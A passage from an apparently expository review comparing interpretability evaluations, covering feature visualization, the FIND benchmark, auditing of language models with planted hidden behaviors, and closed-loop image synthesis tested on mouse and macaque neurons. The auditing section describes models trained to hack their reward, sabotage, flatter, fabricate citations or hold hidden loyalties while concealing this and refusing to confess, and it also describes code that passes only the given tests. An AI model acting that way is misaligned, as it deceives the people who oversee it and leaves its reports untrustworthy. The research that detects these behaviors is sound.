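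A larger study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. Participants chose which of two natural images activated a unit more. They did better when shown natural examples than synthetic ones, and newer, larger models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With natural examples, they scored about 80% on pairs taken from the extremes of a unit's range, but scores dropped sharply when the two images produced less extreme responses.

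In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved by construction that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to its behavior on natural images. Someone with access to a network can change what its visualizations show while leaving its accuracy almost the same. They therefore advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on visualizations of a model that somebody else trained.

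Their next experiment used a standard image classifier that nobody had tampered with. They fed visualizations of its output units back into the network and compared the activity in each layer with the activity that natural images of the same class produce. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two natural images of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between images of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The mismatch therefore extended to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, whereas some difference would be expected in the earliest layers, which respond to simple textures.

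Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualization could guarantee if it worked perfectly. Suppose it gives us the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, along with those two values. For any other image we could guess the midpoint, and we would never be wrong by more than half the range. They proved that no rule for reading the visualization can promise anything better. For every rule and every unit $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same general kind, with exactly the same visualization, for which the rule's prediction $D(x)$ satisfies

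$$\sup_x |f'(x)-D(x)| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Suppose a picture has two pixels, with brightnesses $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and one unit computes $0.9a+0.1b$ while another computes $0.1a+0.9b$. Both respond most to an all-white picture and least to an all-black one, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit's response is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. Although both units are simple weighted sums, we can't determine from the visualization whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. We can be guaranteed to do so only under very strong assumptions, for example if the response is a straight-line function of a single number.

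This worst-case result shows that a second function with the same visualization exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Researchers also usually look at several visualizations alongside natural examples. Still, the theorem fits the human experiments well, since people who had seen only the extremes did badly on images in between. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that the synthesized image strongly excites its unit, which closed-loop tests check on living neurons. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

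### Written descriptions of known functions

In principle, a written description can cover a unit's whole range of responses. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) scores such descriptions using more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. Some are formulas or operations on strings of letters. Others imitate units in a language model, for example by responding to words about road transport, or by returning a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The method being tested can run a function on any input but cannot look inside it, so the benchmark covers only the function's responses.

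The best method tested was an agent built on GPT-4, which chose inputs, looked at the outputs and revised its hypothesis. It failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. In the road transport case, it found that "car" and "bus" scored about 0.98 and "airplane" close to 0, and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right but too broad, because "train" had scored only 0.13. The agent often missed local details like this, including small regions where a function behaves differently.

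How much these errors lower the score depends on the scoring method. For the string functions, another language model used the agent's description to pick the matching example out of three, and it succeeded 82% of the time. When the agent had to write code that reproduced the same functions exactly, it succeeded 23% of the time. A vague description is often good enough to pick the right example from three. The same caution applies to scores for automated interpretation of SAE latents, which also depend on whether a description helps a model choose or predict examples.

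Many failures came from poor searching. The agent tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. When it began with ten words, two of them relevant, its success on functions of this type rose from 56% to 89%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 48% is weak evidence of what current models could do.

The correct answers for the imitation units are also slightly uncertain, because a small language model produces the units' outputs by following an instruction. Words that people had linked to the intended concept scored 0.85 on average, and unrelated words 0.08. The instruction therefore describes each function well, but not exactly.

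### Hidden behaviors in language models

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare tools, and the game cannot be repeated with people who already know the answer.

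Researchers therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start over as often as needed. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when a separate process combined the findings of many parallel runs. In single runs, the agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to its success. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results.

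*AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. There are four models for each behavior because the researchers planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Before the training against confessing, models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time and those trained on conversations about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced both rates to 2% or less.

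The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and received one additional tool in each condition. It made ten guesses at the end, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
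| Writing the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Five other tools use the activations, and they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chatting alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. They helped with one behavior, skepticism about AI regulation, where they raised the auditor's successes on one model from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. But on the same model, two of the text-based tools reached 15, and activation oracles,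 which describe a model's activations in words, reached 14.

Some of the trouble came from the auditing agent, and a more capable one might get more out of the same tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering also made models confess to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

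These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that interpretability was key, but that finding came from a single model, with different tools and a different agent. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against relying on one way of planting a behavior, and their data support the warning. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

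The pattern suggests the best tools work partly by recovering the training material. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may reproduce their content when it continues a text. Another model praised only researchers from Anthropic. When the auditor had it write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work there. The auditor then tested how the model treated such users and found the favoritism. This approach found what the researchers had trained in, which may be enough for a company checking its model for a hidden loyalty. But it requires no understanding of how the model produces the behavior, and a fault that emerged gradually in ordinary training might leave no such text to recover.

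The scoring also ignores false alarms, since nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. Testing for false alarms requires models without a planted fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two such models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones, though the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behavior.

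## Synthesized images tested on real neurons

A synthesized image should strongly excite the unit it was made for, even if feature visualization is a poor guide to how that unit responds to ordinary images. Anyone can check this for an artificial unit by running the image through the network, but checking it for a living neuron takes days. Walker, Sinz and their colleagues (2019) ran this check in mice and called the procedure an "inception loop".

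### The closed loop, day by day

They studied the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. The neurons contained a protein that glows when a cell is active, so a microscope could follow thousands of cells at once. Each of five mice went through the same steps:

1. On the first day, the mouse saw 5,000 different gray-scale photographs for half a second each, and another 100 photographs ten times each. The microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons.
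2. Overnight, the researchers trained a digital twin on these recordings. Its shared core had three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and it also took account of the mouse's eye position, pupil width and running.
3. The same night, they chose 150 neurons and synthesized a most exciting input (MEI) for each one, meaning the image that the twin predicts will drive that neuron most strongly.
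4. On later days, they found the same neurons again by matching three-dimensional scans of the tissue. They showed the mouse all 150 MEIs, 20 times each, in random order with control images.

The synthesis in step 3 starts from random noise. A program repeatedly shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the twin's predicted response, until the image stops improving. This is gradient ascent, and Walker and Sinz regularized it, which means that they added constraints to keep fine-grained noise out of the image. One step is roughly

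$$x \leftarrow B\Big(x+\eta\,S\Big[\nabla_x\,\tfrac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\hat r_n^{(k)}(x)\Big]\Big),$$

where $\hat r_n^{(k)}(x)$ is the response of neuron $n$ predicted by the $k$-th of four copies of the twin, each trained from different random starting weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. $S$ weakens the fine detail in the gradient, and $B$ blurs the image, by less and less as the search goes on. Walker and Sinz set the strength of $S$ by looking at the resulting images, so the method includes some human judgment about what a good image looks like.

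This is feature visualization, which Walker and Sinz took from the existing literature and applied to a neuron's twin, so the experiment tests the technique and the twin together. It is a demanding test of the twin because networks often predict badly on images unlike their training data, and MEIs differ from the photographs the twin was trained on.

### What the mouse neurons preferred

Showing that a neuron responds to its MEI would prove little, since it might respond as strongly to many other images. Walker and Sinz compared the MEIs with four kinds of control:

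- The linear receptive field is the best image according to a simpler model, which predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the pixels.
- A Gabor is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out at the edges. Textbooks describe V1 neurons as preferring such patterns. The twin picked the best Gabor for each neuron from a large set.
- The best masked natural image is the most exciting of 5,000 new photographs, again according to the twin, after cropping to the area that the MEI covers.
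- The last control is the same photograph without the cropping.

The researchers matched the brightness and contrast of the first three controls to those of the MEIs, so stronger contrast alone could not make a neuron respond more to an MEI than to these controls. The first comparison covers all five mice, and the others cover one mouse.

| Control image | Neurons that responded more to the MEI | Significantly more to the MEI | Significantly more to the control |
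|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked natural image | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

If the MEI and the linear receptive field were equally good for every neuron, chance would produce about 19 significant results in each direction among 750 neurons. Instead, 228 neurons responded significantly more to the MEI and 10 to the linear receptive field. The comparison with masked natural images is less one-sided. By chance, about 4 neurons would respond significantly more to the photograph, but 11 did, so for a few neurons the MEI probably was not the most exciting image. Most comparisons for single neurons in the first row were inconclusive because 20 noisy responses to each image are often too few to show which is better.

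The MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, which was surprising because textbooks firmly associate V1 with striped patterns called Gabors. This makes the result more convincing as a test, since an analysis steered towards the expected answer would have produced Gabors.

Walker and Sinz also used each image as a template, predicting a neuron's response to ordinary photographs from how well each photograph matched the template. The MEI made worse predictions than the linear receptive field, even though it excited the neuron more. So an MEI can be correct and still be a poor guide to the neuron's other responses, as we would expect from Geirhos and colleagues' theorem.

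### Which neurons took part

The 150 neurons in each mouse were heavily selected. Walker and Sinz first kept the half of the neurons that responded most consistently to repeated images. They then required each neuron to be in the top 30% both for how well the twin predicted it and for how well the linear model did. These criteria and some spacing rules left 206 to 346 neurons per mouse, from which they took the 150 where the twin had the largest advantage over the linear model.

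The selection excludes noisy neurons, neurons that the twin predicts badly, and neurons whose responses a linear model cannot capture at all. An MEI would be most likely to fail on these cells. The last step also favors neurons for which the MEI should beat the linear receptive field, so the 569 out of 750 is not an estimate for V1 as a whole. Excluding noisy neurons had a good practical reason, because nobody can tell whether an image worked on a cell that responds differently every time. But the experiment shows only that feature visualization works on neurons that the twin already predicts well.

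### Controlling sites in monkey cortex

The same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo reported a similar experiment on macaques in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). They recorded from electrode sites in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway.

To build the twin, Walker and Sinz trained their whole network on neural responses, whereas Bashivan and colleagues started from a network that already recognized objects. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses their recordings, explains that the model of each site drew on the internal activity of AlexNet, an image classifier. The natural-looking pictures were 640 gray-scale images of objects such as cars and faces, placed on unrelated backgrounds.

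The first goal was to push a site's activity beyond its usual range. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the synthesized images produced about 40% more activity on average than natural images. The second goal was to excite one site in a group of 5 to 40 while keeping the others quiet. This worked for most target sites, with little increase in the others' activity. This is the stricter test, because an image that excites every site would pass only the first. Bashivan and colleagues achieved some independent control even over sites that respond to overlapping parts of the visual field, though they call the method "not yet perfect".

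The twin predicted the size of responses with nearly 90% accuracy on natural images but only about 54% on synthesized ones. So it could find images that pushed a site's response in the right direction without predicting well how far they would push it. The senior author, James DiCarlo, also separated control from explanation, telling MIT News, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". DiCarlo's group has since investigated a gentler method, making small changes to natural images to modulate neurons in higher areas (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*).

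### Evolving an image without a twin

Researchers can also search for an image that excites a neuron by measuring the neuron's own response at every step. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues did this in the visual cortex of awake macaques. The evolved images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural images did, and a new image's similarity to the evolved ones predicted how strongly a neuron would respond to it.

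The method needs a generator, an artificial network that turns a list of numbers into an image. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) describe a typical experiment. They begin with 30 random lists, show the monkey the resulting images, and record how strongly one site in the cortex fires at each. A search algorithm uses these responses to propose new lists that are likely to make the site fire more strongly, and the cycle repeats. The response reached half its maximum after about 11 cycles in V1 and the neighboring area V2, and after about 17 in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a higher area involved in recognizing objects.

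Rose and colleagues ran more than 250 of these experiments on two monkeys. They compared the final images with the first generation and with reference images chosen because the recording site responded strongly to them. For each monkey, the table gives the share of experiments in which the final images evoked stronger responses.

| Area | Against the first generation | Against the reference images |
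|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 97% and 91% | 97% and 89% |
| V4 | 86% and 93% | 79% and 67% |
| IT | 71% and 83% | 61% and 55% |

The second comparison slightly favors the evolved images, because the reference images stayed the same throughout and the neurons' responses to them declined. But this decline was small compared with the typical gain from evolution.

This design avoids the twin's errors. In the mouse experiment, if the twin wrongly predicts a huge response to an odd pattern, it will lead the synthesis to that pattern, and the error won't be discovered until the mouse sees the image. In an evolution experiment, a bad pattern gets a low score as soon as it is shown. The disadvantage is that a brain supplies no gradient, so the search must proceed by trial and error, usually for one site at a time, whereas twins can provide MEIs for 150 neurons overnight.

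The search algorithm can still fail. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested it on units in artificial networks, where they could run far more trials than on a real neuron. The generator can also cause errors, because the search can only find images that the generator can produce.

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) measured how much the generator matters by running two searches at once on the same site. One used DeePSim, which mostly produces textures and fragments, and the other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of whole objects. The table shows how many searches significantly raised the firing rate. PIT is the posterior part of IT.

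| Area | DeePSim (textures) | BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

With BigGAN alone, someone might have concluded that the method doesn't work in V1, when the trouble was a generator unsuited to V1 neurons.

In PIT, the two generators often produced very different images that drove equally strong responses. For one site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. A researcher who had seen only the second image might have called the site a bird detector. Wang and Ponce think such pairs of images share a local feature, in this case the curved edge that also forms the bird's neck. To test this, they mapped which regions of each image best accounted for the firing. The two maps from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from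 different sites. The difference is real but small, so some sites may respond to two unrelated things.

They also checked whether a search had reached a peak by changing the final BigGAN image in small steps along various directions and recording the responses. If the response falls off on both sides, the image is at a local peak. If it keeps rising in one direction, the search stopped too early. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that affected the response showed a peak and 12% showed a steady rise or fall. After unsuccessful ones, the figures were 25% and 36%. So the images from successful searches tended to be near a local peak, but the neuron might still respond more strongly to an image that the search never came close to.

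### Known cells first, then mice

An MEI is a single image, but a neuron may respond equally well to many. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for a neuron's invariances, meaning the changes to an image that leave the neuron's response strong. They used both kinds of ground truth, first trying their method on simulated cells whose invariances they knew and then testing its predictions on living neurons.

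For each cell, the method synthesizes 20 varied exciting inputs (VEIs), which should differ from one another as much as possible while each still produces at least 85% of the predicted response to the MEI. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\!\Big(0.85-\frac{\hat r(x_i)}{\hat r(x_{\text{MEI}})},\,0\Big)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j),$$

where $\hat r$ is the twin's prediction and $d$ is the distance between two images, pixel by pixel. The first term penalizes any image that falls below 85%. The second pushes apart whichever two images are most alike, so that the set cannot settle into a few clusters of near-copies.

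The simulated cells came from the classic description of V1 by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation, but only if the light and dark stripes are in the right places. A complex cell responds wherever the light and dark stripes fall. Ding and colleagues modeled them as

$$r_{\text{simple}}=\max(0,\,g_1\cdot x),\qquad r_{\text{complex}}=\sqrt{(g_1\cdot x)^2+(g_2\cdot x)^2},$$

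where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are Gabor patches that differ only in that the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

Shifting the preferred stripes by an angle $\varphi$, where 360° is a full cycle, makes $g_1\cdot x$ about $\cos\varphi$ and $g_2\cdot x$ about $\sin\varphi$, on a scale where the best response is 1. The complex cell's response is then $\sqrt{\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi}=1$ for every shift. The simple cell's response is $\cos\varphi$, which drops below 0.85 once the stripes move by about 32°. A correct method should therefore return stripes in all positions for a complex cell and nearly identical images for a simple cell.

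Ding and colleagues simulated 60 cells of each type, computed each cell's responses to 5,000 photographs, and added neuron-like noise. They then trained the usual twin on the noisy responses and synthesized the VEIs from it. The VEIs were as expected for both types. This tests both the synthesis and the twin's ability to learn the invariance from noisy responses to ordinary photographs.

They then repeated the inception loop on mice, choosing neurons less selectively than Walker and Sinz had. In all but one of the 14 mice in the main experiments, about 79% of the neurons were reliable enough and predicted well enough to qualify. For most of the closed-loop tests, however, they picked neurons with relatively high invariance.

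Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the VEIs produced on average 75% of the response to the MEI, compared with the 85% that the twin predicted. Ding and colleagues rightly describe this as close to the prediction, but the shortfall is statistically significant. In another test, on 149 neurons, they showed individual VEIs 20 times each and found that only 18% were significantly below the 85% mark. This is weak evidence that the rest reached 85%, because 20 noisy responses are often too few to reveal a moderate shortfall. They estimate that a typical VEI in this test produced between 64% and 73% of the response to the MEI.

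The VEIs might have excited the neurons only because they resembled the MEI. To test this, the researchers made two sets of control images that were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the VEIs were. One set consisted of the MEI with random changes, and the other of patches from photographs. Both sets excited the neurons much less than the VEIs did, as the next table shows. The method had therefore found particular image changes that a neuron tolerates, while smaller changes of other kinds weakened the response.

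Using the activity of the whole recorded population, a simple classifier could tell which of two VEIs the mouse was seeing about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is evidence against another possibility, that mice's eyesight is too poor to tell the VEIs apart.

### Testing a description of the invariance

The VEIs suggested a kind of neuron that Hubel and Wiesel had not described. The neuron responds strongly to a fixed pattern in one part of its receptive field. In the other part, it responds to any piece of a certain texture, so the texture can shift without much changing the response. Ding and colleagues call this "bipartite invariance".

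They used the description to make new images that kept one part of the MEI and filled the rest with random pieces of a texture optimized for that neuron. They also tested a simpler, competing hypothesis, that the neuron responds to pieces of a texture across its whole receptive field. The table compares the responses to these images with the responses to the original VEIs. The comparisons come from partly different groups of neurons.

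| Images shown to the mice | Response, as a share of the response to the VEIs |
|---|---|
| Fixed pattern in one part, texture in the other | 86% |
| Patches of photographs, closer to the MEI than the VEIs | 63% |
| MEI with random changes, closer to it than the VEIs | 55% |
| Texture throughout | 31% |

The closed loop could thus be used to choose between two descriptions of the same cells, as well as to check that one image works. Replacing the fixed part with pieces of photographs lowered the response to 55%, and replacing the texture with another neuron's lowered it to 74%, so the content of both parts matters.

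In about 77% of neurons, the textured part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues compare these neurons to units in artificial vision networks called high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They suggest that such neurons help find object boundaries. When they screened images of bird-shaped outlines filled with stripes, the twin predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond most to an image with a boundary in it, but the mice never saw those images.

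In the simulation, the method detected invariance only in cells that had it, but the test covered only the two classic types of cell. None of the simulated cells was bipartite, so the evidence for bipartite invariance comes from the mice, along with checks that the VEIs stayed similar when the researchers changed the twin's architecture or the method of synthesis.

### The same responses from different circuits

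All these experiments confirm predictions about responses rather than mechanisms, and some questions about mechanism would remain even if every possible image were tested. For the complex cell, let $a=g_1\cdot x$ and $b=g_2\cdot x$. The cell might receive $a$ and $b$ from two inputs and take the square root of the sum of their squares. Or it might do the same with inputs from four simple cells, which carry $\max(0,a)$, $\max(0,-a)$, $\max(0,b)$ and $\max(0,-b)$. At least one of the first two values is always zero, and so is at least one of the last two, so the squares still add up to $a^2+b^2$. The two circuits respond identically to every image, so a twin that predicted the cell's responses perfectly could match either circuit.

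Wiring data can help here. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells get their invariance by combining input from simple cells, which implies that neurons tend to be more invariant than the neurons that feed them. Ding and colleagues looked for this pattern in MICrONS, a dataset made by recording the activity of more than 75,000 neurons in a mouse and then reconstructing their connections with an electron microscope.

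Nobody could show new images to that mouse, so the researchers had to derive the invariances from a twin trained on its responses to movies. They first tested this method in three other mice. VEIs made with a movie-trained twin produced 80% of the response to the MEI, compared with a predicted 85%. This twin's estimates of each neuron's invariance correlated at only 0.46 with those from a twin trained on photographs, so the measure is usable but rough.

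The wiring analysis covered 706 connected pairs, formed by 19 neurons and the 570 neurons they connect to. The controls were 18,162 pairs of cells whose branches came close enough to connect but did not. Ding and colleagues measured invariance on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. On average, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending neuron in connected pairs and 0.14 higher in control pairs (p = 0.04). Less invariant neurons formed more synapses for the same amount of contact with other cells, with a rank correlation of −0.49 across the 19 neurons (p = 0.03).

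These may be largely one finding. The receiving neurons were no more invariant on average than the neurons in the control pairs, so the gap between 0.16 and 0.14 probably exists because the less invariant sending neurons make more of the connections. Ding and colleagues present the results as the first evidence of such a hierarchy among individual neurons within a single layer of the cortex. The direction of the difference fits Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, but the difference is small and based on 19 sending neurons in one animal. The analysis also did not test whether the receiving neurons would lose their invariance if any of the sending neurons were switched off.

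## Telling a failed method from a failed brain model

An image synthesized from a digital twin can fail to excite the real neuron for several reasons. The synthesis method may have missed the images that the twin responds to most, or the twin may have predicted the neuron's responses inaccurately. The recording may also have been too noisy, or the electrode may have shifted to another cell overnight. Researchers who use neurons to test interpretability methods have to tell these causes apart. Otherwise, they may blame a good method for the twin's errors.

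Leaving noise aside, the shortfall splits into three parts. Let $r(x)$ be the neuron's average response to image $x$ and $\hat r(x)$ the twin's prediction. Let $x^*$ be the image that would really excite the neuron most, and $x_s$ the synthesized one. Then

$$r(x^*)-r(x_s)=\big[r(x^*)-\hat r(x^*)\big]+\big[\hat r(x^*)-\hat r(x_s)\big]+\big[\hat r(x_s)-r(x_s)\big].$$

The middle bracket is positive only if the search missed an image with a higher predicted response. Researchers can look for such images by repeating the search on the twin, which takes very little compute. They can measure the last bracket by recording the neuron's response to the synthesized image. The first bracket remains unknown because nobody knows $x^*$.

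By this accounting, the error is the twin's whenever it predicts a strong response that the neuron doesn't give, but the search method can contribute to that error. A search looks for the images with the highest predicted responses, and some predictions are high only because they are wrong. A twin that is accurate for nearly every photograph may therefore fail when a method produces strange patterns, even if it succeeds with a method that stays close to photographs.

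### Two methods and two twins

Suppose a researcher compares two methods of synthesizing images to excite a neuron. Pixel search adjusts every pixel freely to raise the predicted response. Generator search is limited to the natural-looking images that a generator can produce. The researcher runs both methods on two twins of the neuron, which use different networks but learned from the same recordings. The researcher then shows the neuron each of the four resulting images many times. An image succeeds if it excites the neuron more than the best photograph from the first day did.

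| Result | Likely cause of the failures |
|---|---|
| Both images from twin 1 fail, both from twin 2 succeed | Twin 1 |
| Both pixel-search images fail, both generator-search images succeed | Pixel search |
| Only the pixel-search image from twin 1 fails | Unclear. Pixel search may have exploited an error that only twin 1 has |
| Only the generator-search image from twin 2 succeeds | Unclear. Pixel search and twin 1 may both be bad, or one of them may be bad and the other unlucky |
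| Pixel search succeeds only on twin 1, generator search only on twin 2 | Unclear. Each method may suit a different twin |
| All four fail | Unclear. The recording, an error that both twins share, or a weakness that both methods share |

Only four of the 16 possible patterns of success and failure, the first two rows and their mirror images, point to a single cause. Wang and Ponce's searches in V1 did not include a twin, but they resembled the second row because one generator succeeded every time and the other never did.

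In the third row, either a better twin or a more cautious search would fix the problem. There may be no further fact about which one caused it.

When all four images fail, the researcher can show the best photograph from the first day again. If the neuron responds to it as before, the recording is probably sound. The images may then have failed because the twins share errors, which is quite possible when both learned from the same responses. The photograph may also have already been close to the neuron's maximum, in which case no image could have succeeded.

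Some checks don't require new recordings from the animal. If a twin predicts a weaker response to its own synthesized image than to some photograph, the search failed. If the two twins' predictions for the same image differ greatly, at least one of them mispredicts the neuron's response. Agreement is less informative, since both may be wrong in the same way.

### Feature accentuation in macaques

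Researchers at Harvard have run half of this design, comparing twins while keeping the synthesis method fixed. They used feature accentuation, which comes from *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024). The method starts from a seed photograph and follows the model's gradients to strengthen or weaken the features the model responds to. It uses no generator, so everything in the final image comes from the seed or the model. It can also target any response level, so researchers can use it to test a twin across the neuron's whole range, not only at the peak.

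*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Binxu Wang, 2025) described the largest version of the experiment. Five macaques saw about 1,000 natural images while electrodes recorded from V4, its neighbor V3 or the front part of IT. Overnight, the researchers built twins on ten pretrained networks, or backbones, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers. Each twin predicted a site's response as a weighted sum of the activations in the hidden layer that predicted that site best. For each of the most reliable sites, each twin then produced 110 images, using ten seeds at each of 11 target response levels. These levels ranged from below to above the responses to natural images. The monkeys saw the new images in a second session.

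All the twins except AlexNet's predicted responses to held-out natural images about equally well, but their synthesized images looked quite different. The images that controlled the neurons best came from twins with adversarially trained backbones, which are networks trained to answer correctly even when images contain small changes designed to cause errors. With the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer, the neurons' responses rose and fell with the target level, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. These images emphasized shapes, while those from the other twins emphasized textures.

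In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail a smaller experiment on regions of IT that respond to faces. They fitted a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained, or robust, one to responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models explained nearly the same share of the variance in responses to new photographs. They differed more when used to make images meant to evoke target responses. At the five most reliable sites in the first monkey, the average correlation between target and actual response was 0.86 for the robust model's images and 0.47 for the standard model's. In the second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust model's images had coherent face contours, while the standard model's had more local texture, such as hair and fur.

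The standard twin must be part of the explanation for the difference. The same sites responded well to the robust twin's images, which rules out a bad recording, and the method was the same for both twins, so it can't be the only cause. However, the experiment doesn't show that the standard twin would fail with every method.

Prince and colleagues also synthesized "controversial" images, for which one twin predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust twin's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reported that the neurons' activity fell for images with a high predicted response from the standard twin and a low one from the robust twin, and rose when the predictions were reversed. Wang concluded that the twins share the features that matter for predicting responses to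 natural images, and that the features found only in the standard twin are more often spurious.

These results are strong but come from few sites. Prince and colleagues chose five sites per monkey for their reliability and compared only one pair of networks. Correlation also ignores scale. If the targets were 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second and the neuron fired at 10, 11 and 12, the correlation would still be 1.

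Digital twins often get the size of an effect wrong. Gaziv and colleagues used a twin of inferior temporal (IT) cortex to design small image changes that would push a group of about ten sites towards a chosen pattern of activity. The twin generally predicted which patterns would be easier to reach, but it overestimated how far the activity would move and underestimated how much else would change.

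### How a good predictor can be a bad controller

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the standard twin's failure. It simplifies the twin to a linear regression, $\hat r(x)=\hat w\cdot x$, where $x$ lists the image's features and $\hat w$ their weights. A feature that hardly varies among natural images hardly affects the twin's predictions for them, so its weight can be badly wrong without lowering the twin's score. But synthesis moves the image in the direction of $\hat w$, where a wrong weight has its full effect.

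Suppose a neuron responds to a coarse feature and ignores fine detail, so its true weights on the two are $(1, 0)$. Across photographs, the coarse feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the fine detail has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the twin has learned the weights $(1, 2)$, its error on photographs has a variance of $(2\times0.01)^2=0.0004$, so it explains 99.96% of the variance in the neuron's true response.

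If we change an image by one unit in the twin's preferred direction, $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, the twin predicts that the response will rise by $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The neuron's response rises by only $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, because most of the change is in fine detail, which the neuron ignores. A correct twin's preferred direction would be the coarse feature alone, and a one-unit change in that direction would raise the neuron's response by 1.

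An error like this is easy to make. With 1,000 photographs and response noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, ordinary regression estimates the coarse weight with a standard error of about 0.016 and the fine weight with a standard error of about 1.6. The Harvard experiments used regression methods that penalize large weights, which should reduce the error for any single feature, but a real twin has far more than two features.

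The example also explains why, as Wang and colleagues report, some twins that could not drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images from other twins would work. If a better twin produces an image with one extra unit of the coarse feature, our faulty twin correctly predicts a rise of 1.

So the verdict "twin 1" in the first row of the table holds only for the methods the researcher tried. The same twin might do well with a method that keeps images within the range of natural variation, and Wang and colleagues want to develop feature accentuation in that direction. Longer recordings would also help, because they would reduce the uncertainty in the weights. But Wang and colleagues' theory deals with a linear model, and a deep network can be wrong in ways that no choice of regression weights would fix.

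### Images unlike the training data

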